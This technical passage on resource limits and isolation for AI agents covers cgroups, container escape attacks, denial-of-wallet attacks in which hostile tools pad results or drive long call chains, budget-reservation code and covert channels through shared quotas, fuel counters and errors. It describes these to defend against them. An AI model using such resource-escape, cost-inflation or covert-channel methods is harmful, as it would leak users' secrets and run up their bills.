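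A memory limit does not reserve memory. *Container Resource Allocation versus Performance of Data-intensive Applications on Different Cloud Servers* (2023) notes that groups still compete for memory with one another and with the operating system. Two groups limited to 1 GB each can both run short on a computer with 1.5 GB free.

Coding agents make these limits hard to set. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured Claude Code on 111 software tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and on 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. They found low processor use and short, large bursts of memory:

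| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average processor use | 13.2% of one core with Haiku, 7.6% with GLM |
| Memory used by the agent program itself | About 185 MB |
| Largest burst | 4,060 MB, in a run that averaged 264 MB |
| Usual length of a burst | 1–2 seconds |
| Fastest growth in memory | About 3 GB per second |
| Time for one task, run three times | 222, 259 and 402 seconds |

The bursts in memory use came mostly from commands that the agent started, such as test suites. A hard limit set to the peak leaves more than 90% of the memory unused most of the time, while one set to the average kills the tests. The kernel has to enforce the limit, because a supervisor that checks once a second would react too late when memory use can grow by 3 GB between checks.

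Killing the whole agent loses the conversation held in memory and means starting the container and agent again, and startup took 31% to 48% of a task's total time. Zheng and colleagues therefore give each command its own control group inside the agent's group. The agent can declare in advance that a command needs a lot of memory. If the kernel kills the command anyway, the agent receives a message with the command's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller.

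A test of the kernel part replayed three recorded runs at 50 times their original speed. The runs needed about 1,233 MB at their peaks but had only 1,100 MB. Without the new controls, the kernel killed one of the three. With them, the system slowed the two less important runs, and all three finished. The test did not include live agents, so it does not show whether agents make good use of the warnings. The prototype also needs changes to Linux that the kernel's maintainers were still reviewing. The measurements themselves cover one agent program and one set of coding tasks, and a task that only reads contracts may have smaller bursts.

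### Work that escapes the limit

Control groups count work done by the processes in a group. In 2019, Gao, Gu and colleagues, in *Houdini's Escape*, showed that a container could make processes outside its group work for it. Their most effective attack used crashes:

1. A program in the container divides by zero and crashes.
2. A kernel thread starts Ubuntu's crash reporter, which inspects the failed program.
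3. The crash reporter belongs to the kernel thread's group, not the container's, so the container's limits do not apply to it.
4. The container starts another program that crashes in the same way.

On a 12-core computer, a container that used 7.4% of one core kept all 12 cores busy. With a stricter limit on the container, total processor use reached 207 times the container's own. Limiting the container to 50 processes reduced this to 98 times. A second container on a different core lost 94% of its computing speed. Docker, which managed the containers, recorded under 16 MB of memory for the attacking container while the computer's memory use rose by about 1 GB.

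A host can block this attack by turning off the crash reporter for confined programs, but other services have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues also ran a container that only called `sync`, which makes the kernel write all waiting data to disk. Another container's sequential writes fell to 2% of their normal speed, while the attacker's recorded disk use stayed at zero.

A WebAssembly program can still slow the rest of the computer. In *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran a program in Wasmtime that repeatedly forced its file data to disk. The computer's write speed fell from 237.5 to 0.1 MB per second. The program itself used about 10% of processor time, but the computer was idle only 75% of the time, and Yu and colleagues attribute the other 15% to work that the kernel did for the program. Some of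 that 15% may have been time spent waiting for the disk, when, as Gao and colleagues note, other programs can still use the processor. The drop in write speed is clearer evidence that the program can slow others, though the drop might be smaller on a fast solid-state drive than on the hard disk in this test.

Yu and colleagues found similar effects when programs created and deleted files or wrote many small pieces of data. A limit on bytes would not stop these attacks because each operation moves little data. Code in a compartment cannot call `sync`, but if `report.write` forces the file to disk after every call, a loop of one-character writes could have the same effect. The host should limit the number of calls as well as their size, and force the file to disk only once, when the report is complete.

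Some resources have no quota. Yang and colleagues describe a table in the Linux kernel that counts open files across the computer. A few hundred processes in one container, each with 1,024 open files, filled it within seconds. After that, neither the other containers nor the computer's administrator could open a file. Another attack filled the memory that the kernel sets aside for data waiting to be written to disk, which cut another container's write speed from 1.2 GB to 32.6 MB per second.

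Linux offered 13 types of control group at the time, and only one, which limited the number of processes, covered a resource that exists only inside the kernel. Yang and colleagues' analysis tool found 1,010 such resources, 501 of which programs could use up repeatedly. Not all of these would allow a practical attack. The researchers tested seven in containers that shared a kernel on four large cloud providers' platforms, and each platform was vulnerable to attacks on at least four of the resources. They considered it impractical to limit every resource separately because the counting would slow the kernel too much.

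Public clouds usually give each customer a virtual machine with its own kernel, which protects against most of these attacks. The protection is incomplete because lightweight virtual machines still rely on drivers in the host's kernel (*OSmosis*, 2023). A shared kernel is a smaller risk within one user's task, since an attack would mainly slow that user's other programs.

### A budget for the contract task

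Suppose the host gives the contract task 20 seconds of processor time, 1,000 MB of memory and 50 MB of disk space. A parent process manages the task and starts two children, the fetcher and the reader. If B is the total for one resource, k is the part that the parent keeps, and f and r are the children's shares, then

k + f + r ≤ B.

| Resource | Total | Parent | Fetcher | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
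| Processor time | 20 s | 2 s | 3 s | 15 s |
| Memory | 1,000 MB | 200 MB | 200 MB | 600 MB |
| Disk space | 50 MB | 5 MB | 20 MB | 25 MB |

The fetcher runs first, as the timing defence requires. It uses 1 second of processor time, saves 12 MB of web pages and exits. The host can then reassign what is left:

- The fetcher's 2 unused seconds go to the reader, which now has 17. The second that it used is gone.
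- All 200 MB of its memory become free, so the reader can have 800 MB.
- The saved pages still occupy 12 MB, which the host charges to the parent. The remaining 8 MB go to the reader, which now has 33 MB.

If a hostile contract then sends the reader into an infinite loop, the host kills the reader after 17 seconds of processor time, leaving the parent 2 seconds to clean up and report the failure. Without that reserve, the reader could have used the whole budget. The task also needs a wall-clock timeout, perhaps two minutes, because a child that waits forever for a reply uses no processor time.

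The host could instead give each child a limit of 800 MB and rely on the parent's limit of 1,000 MB to cap the total. This wastes less memory if the children rarely reach their peaks at the same time. But if the fetcher takes 800 MB while the reader is running, the reader and the parent have to share the other 200 MB. Fixed shares are safer when a hostile web page might control the fetcher. Passing on unused amounts also reveals how much the first child used, which is harmless here because the fetcher has never seen a contract.

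### Cleaning up after a kill

A limit can stop a program halfway through a change. Suppose the reader updates last week's report by emptying the file and writing the new text in two parts:

```js
report.clear();
report.write(firstHalf);
// the host kills the reader here
report.write(secondHalf);
```

The old report is gone, and the new one ends in the middle. Someone who opens it might not notice that the second half is missing. The host can avoid this by having the reader write to a draft and replacing the report only when the reader has finished:

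```js
async function updateReport(code, bank) {
  const draft = await createDraft(bank);       // uses the task's disk space
  const result = await runReader(code, draft); // kills all its processes at a limit
  if (result === 'finished') {
    await flush(draft);                        // force the draft to disk once
    await rename(draft, 'report.txt');         // replace the old report in one step
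  } else {
    await remove(draft);
  }
}
```

On ordinary Unix file systems, renaming a file over another one in the same file system replaces it in a single step, so other programs see either the old report or the new one. The host itself may also fail, for example in a power cut:

| When the work stops | What remains on disk | What a user sees |
|---|---|---|
| While the reader is writing | The old report and part of a draft | The old report |
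| After the reader finishes, before the rename | The old report and a complete draft | The old report |
| After the rename | The new report | The new report |

When the host restarts, it should delete any draft that it has no record of finishing, because a partial draft may look complete. If a task changes several files that must be consistent with each other, the host can write all of them to a new folder and then switch one link to that folder.

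The host also has to stop every process before it removes the draft. If it kills only the reader's main process, a command that the reader started may keep running and writing. The control group setting `cgroup.kill` kills every process in a group, even if some are starting new ones at that moment. Another setting, `memory.oom.group`, makes the kernel kill the whole group when the group runs out of memory, so that part of a task doesn't keep running after the rest is killed. The host should remove the draft and return the memory and disk space to the parent only when the group is empty.

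When a trap stops a program, Wasmtime keeps the memory of the program's instances until the host discards the whole store, so each run should have its own store. Fuel and epochs cannot stop a host function halfway, so a trap never interrupts a host function's write. A timeout around an asynchronous host function can interrupt a write if the function is waiting between two parts of it, so this case needs a draft too.

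Cleanup cannot undo a page request that has already reached the site. Killing the reader may also leave a call to the model provider running, and the user may still have to pay for it. If a retry could repeat something harmful, such as a payment, the host should give each operation an identifier and record it before sending the request. The host can then check with the service whether the first attempt succeeded before retrying.

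The cleanup also uses resources, and the host should count them against the task that caused the cleanup. Otherwise, code could repeatedly exceed its limit on purpose to make the host do work that isn't counted against that limit, much as Gao and colleagues' container did with the crash reporter.

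## Limiting tokens, money and service quotas

A program waiting for a language model uses almost no processor time or memory, so limits on those resources barely affect `while (true) summarise(text)`. A two-minute timeout would end the loop, but code can start many calls at once before then. The `summarise` capability does not limit the number or size of the calls, and the provider charges the account holder for all of them.

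In 2021, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett described denial-of-wallet attacks, which deliberately run up a victim's bill. They studied serverless computing, where a cloud provider charges for each run of a program. Agents can run up similar bills by accident. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking for clarification for eleven days in late 2025, costing $47,000. The system had no budget, and nobody was watching the cost. Retry loops are the largest group in the *Token Budgets* catalogue, with 27 of its 110 entries. The catalogue draws on projects with known spending problems, so it shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

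### Caps on a single reply

Model providers let the caller limit the output tokens in each reply. With a limit of M, a session of n replies can still produce n × M tokens. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set M to 16,384 in *Beyond Max Tokens*, so six replies could contain 98,304 tokens.

In one study, an attacker controlled a tool that the agent already used. The tool led the agent through a long series of calls, each with a long output, before the tool returned the correct result. Across six models and two benchmarks, the agents averaged 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens per request. In the most extreme case, a request that normally took 87 output tokens took 57,255, or 658 times as many.

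The agents usually still gave the right answer, and monitors for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Caps on the tokens or calls in a whole session limited how much an attack could use, but the attack tended to use up whatever the cap allowed. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator with simple stand-ins for real tools.

A cap on replies also leaves out the text that the model reads, which can cost more than the text it writes.

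### The cost of retained history

A model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent usually sends the earlier conversation again each time. The provider then charges again for every tool result in it. Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens and each call leads to a tool result of T tokens. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and so on. In total, N calls process

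N·P + T·(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T input tokens.

For P = 2,000, T = 5,000 and N = 40, this gives

40 × 2,000 + 780 × 5,000 = 3,980,000 tokens.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, give costs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at July 2026 list prices, which work out at $3 per million input tokens. At that rate, the 40 calls cost $11.94 before any charge for output. The next table compares this with sending only the most recent result each time:

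| Calls | Input tokens with full history | Cost | Input tokens with latest result only | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 245,000 | $0.74 | 65,000 | $0.20 |
| 20 | 990,000 | $2.97 | 135,000 | $0.41 |
| 40 | 3,980,000 | $11.94 | 275,000 | $0.83 |

Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the cost of the full history. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers these figures but does not change how they grow. The formula also leaves out the model's replies, which stay in the conversation.

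An agent that writes programs can avoid much of this cost by keeping intermediate results in variables. But its code can also recreate the problem:

```js
let all = '';
for (const name of fileNames) {
  all += contracts.read(name);
  summarise(all); // pays again for every earlier contract
}
```

With 40 contracts of 5,000 tokens each, this loop sends the model 4.1 million tokens. Summarising each contract separately would send 200,000.

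### Padded results from an approved tool

An attacker who controls a tool's results can increase T. Zhang, Xia and colleagues studied this form of denial of wallet in *Persistent Billable State* (September 2026). They assumed that the user's task was genuine and that the operator had already approved the tool, but that an attacker could change what the tool returned.

A small test confirmed that padding in a tool's output adds tokens to every later model call. An agent read a three-page document through a tool that added 400 tokens of padding to each page. The second, third and fourth model calls processed 404, 812 and 1,214 more tokens than in a normal session. When the tool padded only the first page, each later call still processed about 400 extra tokens. When the host removed the padding before the next call, the extra tokens disappeared and the agent still completed the task.

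The main experiment covered 243 runs, including some normal sessions, across six families of models. Zhang and colleagues divided the input tokens in a whole session by those in its first call, and the highest ratio was 14,293. Normal sessions had median ratios from 1.0 to 55.1, depending on the model, so the highest ratio does not mean that the attack made a session 14,293 times as expensive. The ratio also depends heavily on the length of the first prompt. The 40-call example above has a ratio of 1,990 even without an attack, and with a first prompt of 200 tokens it would be 19,540.

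Of 69 attack sessions with a list price, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost $0.025, although those sessions had a different task. On a matched task with only four turns, attack sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as normal ones. The formula predicts a small effect in short sessions because the padding is charged again on only a few later calls.

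Zhang and colleagues then compared what happened when the host kept earlier results in full, replaced them with short lists of facts, or deleted them. They ran the same 12 tasks in two versions, using models from two providers. The cost figures below come from a version in which each result repeated the facts so far, and the success figures come from a version in which the agent needed information from earlier steps.

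| Earlier results | Extra cost of keeping them in full instead | Tasks completed when earlier information was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | – | At least 10 of 12 with each provider |
| Compressed | 21.2% (Groq), 30.0% (Mistral) | 11 of 12 (Groq), 10 of 12 (Mistral) |
| Deleted | 22.3% (Groq), 35.9% (Mistral) | 2 of 12 with each provider |

Compression saved nearly as much as deletion without ruining the work. But the tasks were operations such as addition and sorting, so fixed code could pick out the facts to keep. A host would find it much harder to decide in advance which clauses of a contract will matter later.

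### Four limits before each model call

Compression reduces the size of the history but does not limit the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore added four limits, which the host checks before it sends anything back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The moderate ones were:

| What the host limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens in one call and 50,000 in a session |
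| Growth between calls | 10,000 tokens, or less if the increase is over 2,000 tokens and more than three times the first prompt |
| Tool use | Five turns in a row, three calls in one turn and 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 |

The 40-call example would stop before its fifth call. That call's prompt would have 22,000 tokens, and the first four calls would have cost $0.114. The growth limit would not stop the example, because each prompt is only 5,000 tokens longer than the last, an increase of 2.5 times the first prompt's length.

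Each of the three settings stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. Because recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence, the researchers also constructed seven sequences to test the limits individually, including several that grew slowly enough to pass the growth limit. Another limit stopped each of these slow-growing sequences, and none of the seven cost more than $0.105. Of 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

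The researchers also looked for such limits in public software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They read the full code of 95 randomly chosen repositories and found at least one of the four kinds of limit in 17. Only one repository limited cost, and none had all four. These repositories contain tool servers and connection code, and a host application may apply its own limits. The maintainers of MCP's Python library told the researchers that the host application is responsible for controlling what goes back to the model. An operator therefore can't assume that a tool comes with a spending limit.

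### Different measures of amplification

Dong and colleagues studied a different route, a malicious add-on for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Across three models, requests with the add-on used 2.74 to 16.40 times as many total input tokens as a normal request to the same model. In the largest case, Gemini 2.5 Pro processed 218,697 input tokens instead of 13,337 but wrote only 1,273 output tokens, so a cap on reply length would have made almost no difference.

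At the highest setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about five times its normal input and failed to return an answer. At list prices, the failed request cost $1.01, compared with $0.19 for a successful one.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) measured combined input and output tokens on 127 simulated customer-service tasks. Oversized tool results raised the average for an agent without the paper's defence from 179,400 tokens per task to 912,800.

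| Work | What it counts | What it compares the attack with | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Output tokens for one request | The same request with an honest tool | 658 times |
| *Clawdrain* | Input tokens for one request | A normal request to the same model | 16.40 times |
| *Persistent Billable State* | Input tokens in a session | The first call in that session | 14,293 times |
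| *Bounded Autonomy* | Input and output tokens for a task | The same agent without an attack | 5.1 times |

These figures cannot be used to rank the attacks, because each is a ratio of a different quantity to a different baseline. The most useful number for a specification is the maximum dollar cost of a single task.

### Reserving money before a call

A host that counts a call against the budget only after the call finishes can go over that budget. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If several calls run at once, each can add to the overshoot.

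The host can instead reserve the highest possible cost before the call. Suppose a prompt has 30,000 tokens and the host limits the reply to 4,000. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the call can cost at most $0.09 + $0.06 = $0.15, so the host reserves that amount. If the reply has only 600 tokens, the call costs $0.099, and the host returns the other $0.051 to the budget.

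```js
function makeBudget(total) {       // in millionths of a dollar
  const valid = (n, max) => Number.isSafeInteger(n) && n >= 0 && n <= max;
  let free = total;
  return harden({
    reserve(most) {
      if (!valid(most, free)) throw new RangeError('over budget');
      free -= most;
      let open = true;
      return harden({
        settle(actual) {
          if (!open || !valid(actual, most)) throw new Error('bad charge');
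          open = false;
          free += most - actual;
        },
      });
    },
  });
}
```

The host keeps this object and calls it inside `summarise`, because agent code that held the reservation could report a cost of zero. The check and the subtraction must also happen in one uninterrupted step, as they do here, or two calls could claim the same money. *Token Budgets* reports a test in which child agents sharing a budget overspent in all 30 runs without this protection, but never overspent with a properly locked counter.

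The Bounded Autonomy design uses the same sequence for every model call. The host reserves the maximum, sends the request, records the actual cost and checks the result before the agent sees it. At any moment,

H = S + R + A,

where H is the total allowance, S is what the task has spent, R is what the host has reserved for unfinished calls and A is what remains available. Spending cannot exceed H as long as no call costs more than its reservation.

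That condition fails for some reasoning models, which produce hidden tokens that the provider charges for but does not count toward the reply limit. For these models, the host needs the provider's separate control on reasoning, and the host's own reservation is only a backup.

If the estimate is too high, the host can refuse calls that the budget would cover. The default method in *Token Budgets* estimates tokens from the length of the text and reserves four to six times the actual cost. A call that costs $0.10 could need $0.60 in the budget, so the host would refuse it if only $0.50 remained. Counting tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but it added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call in the paper's tests.

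Besides tracking money, the host needs a separate counter for each service quota. For example, a search service may allow 1,000 free requests a day, and a model provider may limit an account's tokens per minute. The host can delay a call until a per-minute quota refills, but once a daily quota runs out, the task usually has to stop.

### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent that gives work to other agents can divide its money the way the parent process divides memory and processor time. It subtracts each child's share from its own and keeps a reserve. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs, and dividing the rest equally or by each job's expected difficulty. In the contract task, the fetcher needs no money for model calls because it does not hold `summarise`.

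Mistakes in simple budget arithmetic can remove the limit. *Concordat* (2026) describes a library for coordinating agents that tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars. An early version accepted negative allowances, so giving a child −$10 added $10 to the parent's budget. It also let agents continue after their dollar budget ran out. The next version fixed both errors. The library still has no built-in model prices, so each application has to report its own costs in dollars.

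Dividing the work among several agents can also lower its cost. In the earlier example, if five agents make eight calls each instead of one agent making 40, each processes 156,000 tokens. The total is 780,000 tokens, which costs $2.34 instead of $11.94, but no agent sees what the others have read. Chen and colleagues get a similar saving within one task by replacing the conversation at the end of each subtask with a short, structured record of what the next subtask needs.

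### Retries and unknown outcomes

A failed call can cost as much as a successful one, so the host has to charge for every attempt. If a connection breaks after the request leaves, the host may not know whether the provider did the work, and returning the reserved money could let the task overspend. Chen and colleagues keep the reservation open until the host can find out what happened, and do not let the agent simply resend the request. Zhang's Agent libOS charges the maximum if no better figure is available.

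Both choices protect the budget but can stop legitimate work. For example, if ten calls at $0.15 each lose their connections, the host holds $1.50 that the task may never have spent. The host should therefore check the provider's usage records regularly and release whatever held money it can.

Retries need their own limit, because an attacker who can trigger errors could otherwise cause unlimited spending. Chen and colleagues give each subtask one budget, based on what normal runs needed, and never renew it. If a subtask fails or runs out of budget, the agent can draw on a recovery fund that holds 10% of the task's total allowance. The agent gets at most three recovery attempts per task.

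The recovery fund increased the share of tasks that agents completed under all three kinds of attack tested, from 21% to 58%, from 23% to 64%, and from 31% to 55%.

The whole defence worked best against oversized tool results, where it reduced average use by 77% at the highest attack level, while the share of completed tasks fell by 3 percentage points. Against repeated padding, it reduced use by 22.5%, and completion fell from 57% to 43%. Against repeated errors, it reduced use by 5%, and completion rose from 43% to 48%. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks. These results are for one of the two models tested.

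The design works only if the host has a list of a task's steps in advance and can check when each is complete. That is realistic for a refund or a flight change, but much less so for a program an agent has just written to compare contracts.

### When a limit blocks legitimate work

A limit that stops an attack can also stop a legitimate task that looks similar. Zhang and colleagues' moderate limit on consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. They replaced it with a rule that also depends on how fast the history is growing. The new rule interrupted none, but the $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven of the workflows.

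In another test, an agent had 24 legitimate workflows of ten steps each and a fixed limit of $0.10. It completed 13. The limit stopped nine others after nine steps each, so the user would have paid for most of the work and received no result. A second policy released more money, up to $0.16 in total, after the host had verified enough steps. Under this policy, the agent completed 22 workflows, and the average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. Because the second policy also had a higher maximum, the comparison does not show whether checking progress helped or whether a higher limit alone would have been enough.

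The host can also ask a person before it releases more money. In *Concordat*, a model can request this decision but cannot make it. The person needs to see what the task has spent, which steps the host has verified and the most that the next stage could cost. The agent's account of its progress is weak evidence, since a hostile tool result may have shaped it. If the task is unattended, the host can save the completed work and stop, so that the task can resume after a later approval without paying for that work again.

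An attacker can use a tight limit to block work. Suppose a task makes ten calls, with a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 1,000 tokens each. Its input costs $0.195, which fits within a limit of $0.25. If an attacker pads each result to 2,000 tokens, the first eight calls cost $0.216 and the ninth would bring the total to $0.27, so the host refuses that call and the task fails.

The formula helps to choose limits that prevent this. If the host cuts every result to 1,400 tokens, ten calls process at most

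10 × 2,000 + 45 × 1,400 = 83,000 tokens,

which costs $0.249. Padding alone can then no longer exhaust the budget, although the host has to add an allowance for output, and a cut page may lack something the task needs. A hostile result might also persuade the agent to make extra calls, so each tool needs its own limit on calls.

Limits on individual tasks do not cap the total bill. If an attacker can start tasks, for example by sending email to an agent that answers automatically, 10,000 tasks at $0.25 each would cost $2,500. A daily limit on the whole account would cap the spending, but reaching it would also stop every other user's work. The host can avoid this by dividing the daily limit into separate shares, one for each user and one for all unknown senders combined.

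## Preventing limits and errors from leaking secrets

Giving each user a separate share of the daily limit also protects secrets. If two users' tasks draw on one balance, each can learn from a refused call how much the other has spent, and code that has read a contract can signal its contents to the other task by spending more or less. Any limit that two tasks share can leak information this way. *AgenticOS* lists rate limits and budgets among its remedies for covert channels, but a budget shared by code with secrets and code without them opens a new channel.

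### A shared memory quota

Suppose the fetcher, which holds `site`, and the reader, which holds the contracts, run at the same time and share 800 MB of memory. In this example, `allocate` takes a number of megabytes and returns false if the quota has no room:

```js
// Reader
if (text.includes('exclusive')) allocate(600);

// Fetcher, a moment later
site.get(allocate(400) ? '/news' : '/contact');
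```

If the lease contains the word, the reader takes 600 MB, the fetcher's request for 400 MB fails, and the site's operator sees a visit to `/contact`. If the word is missing, the request succeeds and the operator sees a visit to `/news`. The leak bypasses the relay between the two programs, so checking the relay's code would not reveal it. A host that kills programs instead of refusing memory has the same problem, because whether the fetcher survives then depends on whether the lease contains the word.

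The two programs can free the memory and repeat the exchange, and can send several bits each time. If the reader holds one of 64 amounts (0, 10, 20 and so on up to 630 MB), the fetcher can measure the amount by allocating 10 MB blocks until an allocation fails. Each round then carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so a 128-bit key takes 22 rounds.

*Pool-Party* (Snyder, Karami and colleagues, 2021) studied resource pools of limited size that all sites share in ordinary browsers. Two sites that were supposed to be isolated could pass a user's identifier between them by using up a pool or leaving room in it. The attack took 0.6 seconds in Chrome and Edge, and 7 seconds in Firefox and Tor, where it could also link a person's normal and private browsing sessions.

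### Counters, pauses and refusals

Other limits can leak in the same way:

| What the tasks share | What code with the secret does | What code without it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Makes expensive calls, or none | Its next call fails or succeeds |
| Readable instruction counter | Runs a loop, or skips it | A larger or smaller count |
| Garbage collector | Creates many objects and discards them | A pause while the runtime frees memory |
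| Policy check with a visible refusal | Prepares a request that the policy will refuse, or one it will allow | An error, or none |

The reservation system for model calls needs particular care because it returns unused money to the balance after each call, which can reveal the length of the reply to other tasks on that balance.

An instruction counter can leak within a single program. Suppose the host lets code read its remaining fuel, Wasmtime's count of instructions:

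```js
const before = fuelLeft();
if (text.includes('exclusive')) for (let i = 0; i < 1e6; i++);
const used = before - fuelLeft();
site.get(used > 1e6 ? '/contact' : '/news');
```

If `fuelLeft` returns a plain public number, `used` reveals which branch ran. Running the same instructions uses the same amount of fuel each time, so this channel has almost no noise, unlike a clock. The host should either hide the counter or give each reading the label of everything that affected the count.

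Vassena, Soeller and colleagues, in *Foundations for Parallel Information Flow Control Runtime Systems*, demonstrated leaks through the processor and memory in LIO, a Haskell library that labels each thread according to the data it has read. LIO stops a secret thread from writing to a public channel, but the secret thread can change how fast a public thread writes to one. It can do so in four ways:

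- start thousands of threads, which slows the public thread;
- finish early, which doubles the public thread's speed;
- use up the memory, which crashes the program and stops all writing;
- force a garbage collection, which pauses every thread.

Their programs leaked about 2 bits per second without tuning, enough to send a 128-bit key in about a minute. Other researchers had already used garbage collection to leak data in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js.

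On a computer with several cores, a program's own threads can carry out the attack without an outside observer. Suppose the secret thread shares one core with a public thread, while a second public thread has another core to itself. Both public threads write messages at the same rate if the secret thread finishes, but the one sharing its core writes half as fast if the secret thread loops. The second public thread can count the messages from each and work out the secret.

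### Containers and quotas in HiStar

The remedy is to split each resource by confidentiality, so that nothing a secret task does changes what a public task receives. HiStar, a research operating system from Stanford and UCLA, does this for storage. It labels every object and prevents information from moving to less confidential ones. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues) calls the ability to run a machine out of memory "at best a glaring covert channel". HiStar saves all its objects to disk and can remove them from memory, so it has to divide disk space rather than memory.

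Every object in HiStar, such as a file or a thread, belongs to a container, and containers can hold other containers. Deleting a container also deletes everything that exists only inside it. An administrator can therefore reclaim space from a task without permission to read its data.

Each object has a quota, and HiStar calculates a container's usage by adding the quotas of the objects inside it, not the space they have used. Suppose a container holds a reader with a quota of 600 MB and a fetcher with a quota of 200 MB. HiStar counts 600 MB for the reader whether the reader has stored 5 MB or 599 MB, and the fetcher always has its 200 MB.

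Reducing a quota can still leak information. An attempt to reduce the reader's quota from 600 MB to 300 MB fails if the reader has already used more than 300 MB, and the failure reveals that fact. HiStar therefore lets a thread reduce an object's quota only if the thread may read the object. Increasing the quota does not require this permission.

When two containers share an object, HiStar counts the object's full quota against both. A 12 MB copy of a tenancy law uses 12 MB of each container's quota, and if one container drops the copy, the other's usage doesn't change. This wastes some quota, but if the two split the 12 MB between them, one's usage would suddenly increase when the other exited.

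HiStar applies the same principle to shared services. Before a task sends private data to a service that signs documents, it creates a confidential container. The work then runs in a copy of the service that uses the task's storage. If the work used the service's own quota, the service could learn something about the data from the amount used.

Serial numbers can reveal how much of something others have used. HiStar creates identifiers for its label categories by encrypting the value of a counter. Without the encryption, a thread that created two categories could learn from the gap between their identifiers how many others had been created in between.

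Some Unix programs need to reveal a little information, so HiStar lets the owner of confidential data permit up to three kinds of leak: that a process has exited, that it needs a different quota, and the name of a new file. File names carry the most information. For more secret work, Zeldovich and colleagues suggest fixing the quotas in advance and revealing only the exit. They ran a virus scanner with none of these permissions, and a small trusted program killed it after a set time to limit what it could leak through covert channels. HiStar does not divide processor time into fixed quotas, so confidential code can still signal by slowing other programs.

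### Processor time and memory in LIO-PAR

LIO-PAR, Vassena and colleagues' design for a safer LIO, divides both memory and processor time. *Multi-core IFC*, a two-page paper by Soeller and Stefan, had outlined the idea earlier. In LIO, a thread can only create threads at least as secret as itself. A parent can therefore give each child a fixed part of its own resources without the child's secrets affecting the amount.

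When a thread creates a child on the same core, it splits its memory limit H and its remaining processor time B:

H = h₁ + h₂ and B = b₁ + b₂.

The parent keeps h₁ and b₁, and the child gets h₂ and b₂. The runtime copies any data the child needs into the child's memory. Each thread collects its own garbage, using its own processor time, so a collection never pauses another thread.

If the child finishes early, its time does not go to anyone else. The core stays idle for the child's turn until the parent explicitly kills the child and takes back its resources. Suppose a core runs 100 steps per cycle, and a public parent has given a secret child 40 of them:

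| What the secret child does | Parent's steps with equal sharing | Parent's steps in LIO-PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Runs for the whole cycle | 50 | 60 |
| Has already finished | 100 | 60 |

With equal sharing, the parent can tell whether the child has finished. LIO-PAR prevents this, but the core wastes 40 steps in every cycle after the child finishes.

Letting threads kill their child threads could create another leak. A public thread could start a public child, read a secret, and then kill the child or not, depending on the secret. LIO-PAR blocks this by preventing a thread from reading data more confidential than the starting label of any of its living children. A program has to read such data in a new child instead.

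Vassena and colleagues proved that the design satisfies timing-sensitive noninterference. Let c ≈ d mean that two states of the whole system look the same to a public observer, and let c → c′ mean that every core takes one step. The theorem states that

if c ≈ d and c → c′, then there is a state d′ such that d → d′ and c′ ≈ d′.

If two runs differ only in their secrets, one cannot get stuck while the other continues, because d′ always exists. Applying the theorem repeatedly shows that the runs look the same to the observer after any number of steps, so the observer sees the same public events at the same steps. This guarantee is stronger than LLMbda's termination-insensitive one, and it means LIO-PAR can safely let every thread read a clock and the size of its own memory.

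The theorem measures time in steps of the model, so LIO-PAR would still need time protection from the operating system to prevent leaks through the cache. The proof also leaves out the scheduler's own running time and channels such as file locks.

LIO-PAR gives up much of the sharing that makes ordinary runtimes efficient. Threads with different labels cannot use the same object in memory, and idle processor time is wasted. Programmers must set limits for each thread, and a thread with too little memory may spend most of its time collecting garbage. Building LIO-PAR would require a major redesign of Haskell's standard runtime. Vassena and colleagues consider its restrictions reasonable for web applications and some embedded systems.

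The memory budget for the contract task follows the same rule with ordinary processes, and the reader can use any memory the fetcher leaves unused. If the reader ran first and the fetcher got the remainder, the fetcher could learn how much memory the reader had used. In that case, the host should fix the fetcher's amount before the reader starts.

If fixed shares waste too much, the host can adjust them occasionally and calculate the most information the adjustments could leak. For example, if the host chooses one of four possible splits once a day based on what secret tasks used, its choices reveal at most 2 bits a day.

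### Errors and programs that never finish

An error can leak even if its message contains no secret text:

```js
try {
  compare(lease); // throws an error if the lease has no end date
  site.get('/news');
} catch {
  site.get('/contact');
}
```

The operator learns whether the lease has an end date. The host can prevent this by treating the failure as part of the secret. In the next example, `wrap` and `unwrap` belong to the host, and the function `f` holds no capabilities:

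```js
function mapSecret(secret, f) {
  try {
    return wrap({ value: f(unwrap(secret)) });
  } catch (error) {
    return wrap({ error });
  }
}
```

The caller gets a wrapper whether `f` succeeds or fails, and cannot open it to find out which. TACIT handles exceptions in a similar way.

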